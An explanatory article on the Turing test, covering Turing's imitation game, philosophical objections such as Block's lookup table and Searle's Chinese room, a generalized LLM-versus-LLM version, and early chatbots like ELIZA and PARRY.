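# The Turing test and its successors: how machine intelligence has been tested, and why open-ended tasks are hard to turn into tests

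## What did Turing propose, and what was it meant to show?

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its conversation. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often get it wrong. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis for the general-purpose computer, proposed this "imitation game" in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?"

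Much of the current argument about the test concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further to converse and carry out tasks. Researchers mostly compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Diane Proudfoot explains in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that a benchmark gives every system the same tasks and typically ranks machines against one another, while Turing's game sets a machine against a person and leaves the questions open. The idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, underlies both, though people define it in different ways.

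### From Descartes to a game of chess

René Descartes had the idea underlying Turing's test in 1637, when he argued that no machine could ever hold an open conversation. In the *Discourse on the Method*, he granted that craftsmen might build an automaton that utters words, even one that asks what you want when touched in one place and cries out that it hurts when touched in another. But he thought it would never arrange its words to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. By the reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes should therefore have accepted open conversation as a fair test of his claim, since a machine that could keep one up would be evidence against him.

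Turing knew Descartes's argument. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, where Turing worked, quoted it in a 1949 lecture on why machines do not equal brains. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reports that Turing marked the passage in pencil in his copy of the lecture.

By then Turing had already tried an imitation game with chess. His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" ends with an experiment involving three men. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand. C plays against an opponent in another room, either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a version of this experiment. He concluded that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the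 thing itself, and that someone who has worked out the rules behind the moves will no longer see intelligence in them.

In 1948 Turing already thought that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, since it was the most human, but he set it aside because it seemed to need sense organs and the ability to move about. In Gonçalves's reconstruction, Turing's critics persuaded him to switch from chess to conversation. At a Manchester seminar in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi distinguished the formal rules of a logical system from the informal ones that govern human behaviour. Chess was unimpressive by this distinction because anyone can write down its rules. Jefferson had named speech as what sets humans apart. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation, so a machine's success at it would be harder to dismiss. However, a conversation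 needs a judge, whereas everyone can see who has won a game of chess.

### The rules of the imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a party game rather than definitions of "machine" and "think". He argued that relying on ordinary usage to define them would turn the question of whether machines can think into an opinion poll. In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who tries to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's haircut when asked about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help, but writing that she is the woman doesn't settle the question because the man can write the same thing. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

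With a machine in play, and with the details that Turing scattered through the paper put in order, the game runs like this:

1. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the two witnesses only as X and Y. One is a human being and the other a digital computer.
2. All three communicate in typescript, ideally by teleprinter, so that voices and looks give nothing away.
3. The interrogator may ask about almost anything but cannot demand a physical demonstration. A witness is free to boast about strength or beauty.
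4. The machine tries to bring about a wrong identification. It may lie, stall or make deliberate mistakes. The human witness tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth.
5. The interrogator declares which witness is which.
6. Over a number of games, one compares how often interrogators go wrong with how often they go wrong when a man and a woman play.

Turing thought the typed format drew a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. His sample answers show what he expected of a good player. The imaginary machine declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add two numbers, giving an answer that is off by 100.

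A longer sample dialogue shows how hard Turing thought an interrogator could press. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the witness replies that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would surely not mind being compared to it. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing likened this to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Each question depends on the last answer, so the candidate cannot prepare the whole exchange.

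In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden witness at a time, on many occasions, and the witness is sometimes a man, to stop jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking. To pass, the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, and it may use tricks such as pausing before it answers or misspelling words. Jack Copeland, the editor of Turing's papers, thinks the 1950 format is better, because an interrogator who knows that exactly one witness is human cannot call both of them machines, while a juror determined not to be fooled can call every human witness a machine.

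### How a prediction became a pass mark

None of these rules includes a score. Turing's standard in 1950 was a comparison with the man–woman game, and he did not say how long a game should last or how many games a verdict would need. The numbers people now attach to the test come from his predictions in a different part of the paper. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He added that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

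This was a fairly modest forecast of progress. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time does much better than chance, so a machine at the predicted level would still lose most of its games. In 1952 Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying it would take at least 100 years. He may have grown more pessimistic, but Copeland suspects that the 1952 answer concerned a more substantial kind of success, which would mean that Turing never regarded 30% deception in five minutes as real success. In a 1951 radio talk, however, Turing had thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man or a machine was answering.

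People came to treat Turing's forecast as a pass mark largely because it specified a time limit, a type of interrogator and a rate. Gonçalves calls it the least underspecified version of the test and says promoters of practical contests adopted it for that reason. Turing had encouraged them a little by writing that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment. So when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition, people claimed it had "passed the Turing Test". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this confuses the test with one prediction about it, since the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. Copeland notes that some commentators even reversed the figure, claiming Turing had predicted that machines would deceive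 interrogators 70% of the time.

Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two other scoring rules in use. Under one, interrogators have to pick the machine as the human more often than they would by guessing. The other compares the machine's success with that of men posing as women in the man–woman game. The choice of rule can change the result. A machine that interrogators mistake for the human in 35% of games would pass by Turing's forecast but fail by the chance rule. By the comparison rule, it would pass only if men posing as women fool interrogators in no more than 35% of games.

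### Definition, evidence or thought experiment

Early researchers in artificial intelligence took the game as a definition. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 of "the Turing definition of thinking" and liked that it could be applied by watching behaviour, without appeal to consciousness. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) connects that phrase with how the field's founders stated their problem, which was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Turing's own wording gives some support to reading the game as a definition, since he wrote that his new questions "replace" the old one.

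Turing's other remarks go against reading the test as a definition of thinking. "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," he told his BBC colleagues, adding that if pressed he could offer only a sort of buzzing inside his head. The 1950 paper provides a better argument. In it, Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would lose the game, just as slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, yet a definition of thinking would have to include it. Copeland concludes that success is at most a sufficient condition for thinking. He compares it to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although some living people cannot do it.

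The philosopher James Moor drew a weaker and more defensible conclusion in 1976, that the game is a source of inductive evidence. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* includes a passage in which Moor argues that if a machine passed a rigorous version, we would have good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent. This fits the comparison with an oral examination, since an examiner also infers understanding from answers and can be wrong. It fits less well with Turing's statement that "Can machines think?" is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the question has no meaning, it is hard to see what the evidence would support. Turing later softened on this point, saying in 1952 that his question was not the same as whether machines think but "near enough for our present purpose".

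Gonçalves doubts that Turing was designing a practical test and reads the game as a thought experiment. He points out that Turing kept changing the players. The paper contains four line-ups: man against woman, machine against woman, machine against machine, and machine against man. A careful experimenter would have settled on one and said how many interrogators to recruit. The physicist Ernst Mach, however, had described this kind of variation as the basic method of thought experiments. If we imagine a stone falling from greater and greater heights, until it is as far away as the moon, nothing suggests that it would suddenly stop tending to fall, so we come to see the moon itself as a falling body. On this account, Turing's line-ups work the same way. A man can pass for a woman despite their physical differences, and a digital computer can pass for another calculating machine despite theirs,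 so there is no reason to expect a sudden break when the computer's opponent is a human being.

Turing's paper spends about three pages on the proposal and more than eighteen on the discussion, which also suggests that he meant the game as a thought experiment. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy, and recalled Turing reading parts of it aloud with a giggle. But Turing did carry out a chess experiment, and his 1952 precautions against lazy jurors would be odd if nobody was ever to play the game. Reading the game as a thought experiment explains why its rules are so loose, but does not show that running it is a mistake. Gonçalves himself cites Mach's remark that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones.

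Taken literally, Turing's first formulation puts a machine in the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman, so the machine should pretend to be a woman too. Susan Sterrett argued in 2000 that the paper therefore contains two different tests. In one, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, and their success at this demanding task is compared. In the other, the machine tries to pass as human. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman, because a later passage gives the part of B to a man, and in Turing's 1952 description the machine has to "pretend to be a man". But Copeland still treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring.

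Gonçalves traces the gender element to Jefferson, who had argued that sex hormones shape behaviour in ways no machine could copy. Jefferson thought a mechanical tortoise might fool a human onlooker, but a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". B has the same role in the imitation game as the real tortoise, a genuine member of the species who exposes the artificial one. Turing included B only in the 1950 paper's version of the game, where he was answering Jefferson directly.

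Only the first of these readings directly conflicts with what Turing said he was doing. A thought experiment can take its details from an opponent's lecture and still describe a situation that would count as evidence if it happened. Proudfoot also suggests, building on the 1948 remark about our own state of mind, that a machine thinks if we respond to it in the game as a thinking thing. The interrogator would then both apply the test and be part of what it measures.

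### The objections and the child machine

Nearly half of the 1950 paper deals with nine objections, some of which Turing answered briefly. To the claim that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, he replied that God could presumably give a soul to a machine. He suggested that people who dreaded the idea of thinking machines needed consolation rather than refutation. He thought people believed machines could never do certain things, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, because the machines they had seen were so limited. He gave longer answers to Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine originates nothing and to the objection from telepathy. He considered the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming and proposed a telepathy-proof room for the test.

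Jefferson raised the deepest objection. He had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet in practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of those who pressed the objection to give it up rather than accept that they could know of no mind but their own. Jefferson was asking more of machines than of other people. Turing's reply does not establish that a machine which talks well feels anything, nor did Turing claim that it did. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before his question about machines could be answered.

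The mathematical objection rests partly on a theorem of Turing's own. Any digital computer set to answer yes-or-no questions, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some questions about the behaviour of machines wrongly or never answer them. These include certain questions about machines closely related to itself. An interrogator who knew the right question could, it seems, expose the computer, and some people concluded that the human intellect is free of this limitation. Turing replied that nobody had proved this, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since another may well answer the question correctly.

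A third objection is that a digital computer cannot mimic the nervous system, because the computer moves in discrete steps while the nervous system varies continuously. Turing accepted this difference but argued that the interrogator could not make use of it under the rules of the game. He imagined a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, giving slightly inexact values for π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would have great trouble telling the two machines apart.

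Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view, and offered a plan of research instead. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might produce the necessary program in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it. Rewards would make the behaviour that led to them more likely to recur, and punishments would make it less likely. Both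 carry little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some symbolic language. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing expected a machine to pick up human fallibility naturally as it learned from experience, "without special 'coaching'". In a lecture of about 1951, he called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produce a structure someone had decided on in advance. Gonçalves infers that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player, and that nobody has therefore ever seen a practical Turing test. But Turing also described a machine prepared for the test. In reply to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, he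 wrote that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately put errors into its arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. He saw the tension between this and his remark about coaching, and in a parenthesis he left the reader to reconcile the two.

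## Would passing the test prove that a machine is intelligent?

Turing conceded that a thinking machine might lose his game, so failing the test doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence. At most, passing proves that it has intelligence, and even that is open to doubt. Shannon and McCarthy noted in 1956 that someone could in principle build a machine with a stored response to every possible input. Such a machine would pass without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking.

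### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, turned this remark into a full argument. He set aside the human judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced, and asked only whether a machine could reply sensibly to anything an interrogator typed. The argument goes like this:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous.
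2. In some of these conversations one party replies sensibly throughout. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write them all down, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
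4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly for an hour to whatever the interrogator types, and would pass any test of that length.
5. All it does is match strings. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any wit in its replies to the people who wrote them.
6. So the capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

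Block supports the fifth step with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop taking his play as a sign of talent, and Block thinks we should treat the machine the same way.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes the same step in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Suppose that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. McDermott points out that a programmer could convert it into a table automatically, without a team of writers, much as programmers already trade memory for speed. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. One can answer that the thinking took place while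 the program was filling in the table and that the machine only replays it, but the table's lack of intelligence is still less obvious than a toaster's.

The more familiar objection is that the table would be too large to build. Suppose the two parties exchange only four messages of ten words each, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The 40 words allow 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would be smaller than this, because most of those word sequences are gibberish and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type. If we count only the interrogator's two messages, the total drops to 10⁶⁰, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Two more messages from the interrogator bring it back to 10¹²⁰. Block's rough estimate for a full hour is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

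Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That reply works well against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, since one imaginable exception defeats a definition. It is much weaker against Turing, who refused to define thinking. It is also much weaker against James Moor's view that a pass would be good evidence of intelligence, because evidence can be good even if we can imagine a case in which it would mislead us.

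### How soon would the table run out?

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts Block's logic but asks what a pass would tell us about machines that could physically exist. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) borrows a method in which a "prover" convinces a "verifier" of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its nodes and asks which network it was. The prover can work out the answer if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the scrambled copy then matches both. A bluffing prover has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of surviving k rounds, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds. The verifier never gets a strict proof, but the chance of being fooled soon becomes negligible.

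Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. He counts a machine as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If an interrogator tries k of them at random, a machine without this capacity has a probability of less than e to the power −k/16 of responding sensibly to more than three quarters. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

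A machine could do well on a fixed list of questions by storing the answers, and its storage would grow only in proportion to the list. To do well on half of everything an interrogator might ask, it would need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The calculation above assumed a free choice from 1,000 words, which takes about ten bits per word, but English carries only about five because context makes many words predictable. At that rate, the table would exceed the universe's capacity after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A tighter estimate from the physics of gravity puts the capacity at about 10¹²⁰ bits, which lowers the limit to about 80 words.

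Even that is too generous, because a machine spread across the universe could not retrieve its answers in time. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for the speed of light and calculates a limit of about 27 seconds under the most favourable assumptions. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds, or about 19 words.

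Block's argument works for a conversation of any length fixed in advance, because he can describe a table for it, and he points out that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. In practice, though, length matters a great deal, because the designer of a real table has to double its storage for each extra bit of conversation, which is a fifth of a word.

Shieber acknowledges that his argument answers only Block's objection. It rules out memorisation but leaves open whether everything that converses without memorising is intelligent. It also depends on the interrogator asking questions that the machine's makers cannot predict. If the interrogator keeps to a subject the makers have prepared for, the transcript will look just as good but prove nothing. Shieber therefore thinks a test gives proof only to the person who conducts it, not to others who read the transcript.

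Tricks can also reduce how much a program needs to store. Block describes ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions about them. It had only about 200 lines, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People also lose track of conversations, get bored and ramble, so Block suggests that a fairly small table combined with such tricks might do as well as most of us. Shieber's calculation does not apply to such a hybrid, which only a more searching interrogator would expose.

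### Are large language models lookup tables?

An LLM is far too small to be Block's machine. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, occupies about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if each parameter takes up 16 bits. By Shieber's reckoning, a pure lookup table of that size could cover only about nine words of conversation. If the model can keep up an unrestricted conversation for longer than that, it must be working out replies to sentences that nobody stored. It may also have memorised a good deal, since LLMs can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. It is harder to tell whether the rest of what it does is more like Weizenbaum's tricks or more like reasoning.

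Block's argument doesn't imply that LLMs are unintelligent merely because they learned from human writing. He rejected the objection that he would have to call every machine with intelligent designers unintelligent. He said that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own despite our parents' efforts. He considered the lookup table unintelligent because its processing is so elementary.

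This makes it hard to use an LLM as a counterexample to either side. An LLM would be a real-life version of Block's machine only if it struck people who understood its workings as plainly unintelligent, as the table does. It would refute Shieber's defence of the test only if it passed by memorising, and it is too small to do that. We could use it to confirm that a pass means intelligence only if we had an independent way to know that it was intelligent. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) asks separately whether LLMs have passed, whether they have passed in the right way, and whether they are intelligent. He thinks they may not be intelligent, but agrees with Turing that this matters less than whether we take them to be.

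### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a different argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out other characters as the rules direct, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's. The room would pass a Turing test in Chinese, but the person inside understands none of the conversation. A computer also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, however good the answers are.

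Searle's rulebook could be sophisticated enough to contain a complete, compact model of human reasoning, so Shieber's limits on storage don't rule it out. Searle's conclusion is also much broader than Block's, because Block objects only to one very simple way of producing replies and thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent.

The best-known reply is that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that there would then be two systems in one head, and that asking the English speaker would not show whether the other one understands Chinese. In another reply, the program simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one. Searle compared this to simulating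 a storm, which makes nobody wet. He thought the program would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding.

Other critics would put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, to give its symbols some connection with the things they stand for. Searle countered that the camera would only supply more symbols. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad nevertheless builds on the robot idea. He accepts that a mindless symbol-manipulator could pass by text alone and proposes a "Total Turing Test", in which the machine must also match what people can do with their bodies. Harnad thinks this version is immune to Searle's argument, but he doesn't think any Turing test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

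Searle's argument is about understanding. Harnad describes its target as the belief that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant and that the Turing test is decisive. If "intelligence" means the ability to answer well and solve problems, the room has it by assumption, and Searle doesn't need to deny that. If it means having thoughts or reasons, as Block uses the word, it's hard to see how something could be intelligent and understand nothing. In that sense, the Chinese room counts against treating a pass as proof of intelligence. Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether we look for understanding in the person or in the whole system, and better conversation from the room wouldn't settle that.

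### Could an intelligent machine fail?

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agrees with Turing that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but objects that hardly anything except a human being could pass. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can certainly fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests for flying like a seagull rather than for flight in general.

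French thought that an interrogator could always expose a machine that had not lived a human life by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. In one example, the interrogator first asks a sample of people to rate invented words on a scale from 0 to 10, then asks both witnesses to do the same. They rate how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal, and how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expected people to dislike "Flugblogs" because it calls up "thug", "ugly" and "blob", while "Flugly" on a teddy bear suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". The witness whose ratings are closer to the sample's is almost certainly the human.

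Programmers cannot prepare for every invented word, because the supply is practically endless. French thought a machine could acquire the right associations only by experiencing the world as we do, including falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. Banning questions about invented words wouldn't help, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses only familiar words, but answering it well requires knowing that children hide in dry leaves, which isn't part of any definition of them.

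Turney (2001) disputed the claim about experience. He showed that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions appropriately by using statistics from a very large collection of text. This works because people's writing reflects their associations, which a program can learn from the text. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of such writing, so French's questions are probably much less effective at exposing a machine now than they seemed in 1990.

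His main point still holds, however. A machine that rates "Flugly" as we do resembles us in this respect. A very intelligent machine that had learned from something quite different might be recognized as a machine at once. French also thought the test could not be repaired, because conscious thought is too entangled with the associations beneath it. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he argued that computers should interact with people and stop imitating them.

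### Hiding ability, and Dennett's defence

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test was harming research. They complained that a machine must conceal anything it does better than people. The winner of the Loebner competition, a public contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford called the ideal contestant an "artificial con artist" and compared the whole effort to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Some judges in the competition also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs of information.

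They also criticised the test as an experiment. It is designed to find no difference between machine and human, and an interrogator may find none either because the machine is good or because the questions were poor. They added that the test cannot measure partial progress, since a player who is unconvincing a tenth of the time will almost always lose. This goes too far, because one can count how often a machine wins over many games. But that count measures successful deception, so a machine that becomes much better at arithmetic won't win more often if it has to hide the improvement.

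The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended the test ten years earlier in his essay "Can Machines Think?" He argued that a short conversation with no limits on its subject is a very severe probe. He compared it to judging whether a city is great by checking whether, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch professional sport there. These attractions don't make a city great, but a city that offers them all will normally have a great deal else. The check would be worthless if a small town arranged them just to get onto the list. Dennett did not believe that a machine could prepare for open conversation in the same way. He thought nothing could win the game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. Shieber quotes his verdict that Turing's test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

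Shieber's arithmetic gives this some support, since even a minute of conversation could go in more directions than any table could cover. But the interrogator has to use that freedom. Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and Rapaport applies the distinction to LLMs. Someone who chats with a model without wondering what it is may take it for intelligent, while an expert who knows its weaknesses looks for and finds them. The same model can pass with one and fail with the other, so a win rate means little unless we know how aggressively the interrogators probed.

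Dennett's defence also applies only to machines that pass the test. Hayes and Ford could accept it and still say that researchers should pursue a different goal, because a machine doesn't have to seem human to be intelligent or useful.

### Removing the human

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, keep the interrogation but no longer require anyone to imitate a human. In their Generalized Turing Test, an AI system B questions a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is a different system, A, with instructions to imitate B. B must decide which it is talking to. If p(A, B) is the probability that B decides correctly, then A passes against B when

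p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance above pure chance. The researchers then write A ≥ B. The thought is that if A can imitate B well enough to survive B's own questions, it probably has at least B's abilities. Turing's game becomes a special case in which humans do the questioning and are also the thing to imitate.

Nine LLMs played 2,160 games of this test, and each model's score combined its success at imitating with its success at detecting imitators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored highest, and the small model Ministral 8B scored lowest. This ranking broadly agrees with those from established benchmarks, even though the test has no fixed set of questions. Developers therefore can't train a model on the questions, and the test gets harder as the interrogators improve. It could also compare systems that are too capable for humans to judge. Extra turns helped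 the stronger interrogators. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude judged correctly in 40% of games with a single turn and in 90% with three or more.

Without a human yardstick, a ranking of machines against one another cannot show that any of them is intelligent, or how close any of them comes to a person. Style also still matters, because the test relies on imitation. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that 88.5% of games included questions about matters such as a model's identity, style or formatting. Only 7.2% included questions of substance, such as mathematics or logic, and no questions of the first kind. Most results held when the researchers told some of the models to ignore style and identity, so style cannot explain the whole ranking.

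The comparison also depends on how well B asks questions. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling the other models in 91% of games, but it was right only 55% of the time as interrogator. A weaker model can therefore come close to "A ≥ GPT-5.4" simply because GPT-5.4 is bad at catching impostors. A may also pass against B, and B against C, without A passing against C. With no allowance above chance, A passed against C in just under 60% of such chains.

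French's seagull problem also arises here in a new form. If every copy of B knows a password and asks its partner for it, B will expose any imitator that doesn't know the password, however capable. Mitropolsky and colleagues address this by letting A question a copy of B before the game, so that A can ask for the password. In their trial, this made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost impossible to detect, but it made some other imitations worse, possibly because the imitator exaggerated a few quirks it had picked up from the copy.

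## What happened when the test was run?

The first programs to do well in tests like Turing's could barely handle language. Their designers gave them characters that people expect little from, such as a therapist who only asks questions or a boy writing in a foreign language. LLMs have since done far better, though the most striking results also depend on giving the model a character to play.

### Programs with an excuse

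Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966. The program scans each sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to the highest-ranked one. Each rule has a pattern for splitting up the sentence and a template for the reply. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", one pattern finds "you" and "me" and extracts the words between them. The template inserts them into a stock question to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule doesn't depend on what "hate" means and would work the same way with a made-up verb. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

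In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman complains that men are all alike, and ELIZA asks in what way. She says that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA answers "Your boyfriend made you come here", which is her own sentence with the pronouns changed. Later she types just "Bullies". ELIZA has no rule for that word, so it goes back to her earlier statement and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The question looks like a therapist making a connection.

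Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask very simple questions without seeming ignorant. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and she says "Tell me about boats", you assume she has a reason for asking. The tendency to see human qualities in such a simple program is now called the "ELIZA effect", and it can occur even when people know they are talking to a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and still wanted to talk to it in private.

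In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University ran a test closer to Turing's. Their program PARRY imitated a man with paranoid schizophrenia who thought the Mafia was after him. It kept scores for fear, anger and mistrust. These rose when an interviewer raised a sensitive subject, and higher scores made its replies more hostile or evasive. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Colby's group then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked them to identify the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, about as many as guessing would produce.

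PARRY simulated a patient with a mental illness, so a psychiatrist could take an irrelevant or angry answer as a symptom. The procedure also made the program harder to detect. The interviewers did not know that a computer was involved, so they had no reason to try to expose it, and the psychiatrists who read the transcripts could not ask anything. Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a program that never responds as a simulation of a patient who never responds.

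Regular public contests began in 1991 with the Loebner Prize, which the businessman Hugh Loebner funded. Each year the best program won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars. According to Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, a program could win silver by fooling half the judges in the three-party game, and gold by passing Harnad's "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body. No program won silver or gold. The games lasted from 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year. The contest stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out, as Biever reported in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (2023).

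Stuart Shieber criticised the first contest in a 1994 article. The test's strength is that judges can ask about anything, but the organisers had limited each conversation to a single subject and told the judges not to use trickery. The winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its subject, so judges could put its irrelevant replies down to whimsy. Five of the ten took it for a person. Shieber also thought an annual prize was premature. He compared it to a flying contest in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which people would have won by building bigger springs to jump with, without getting any closer to flight.

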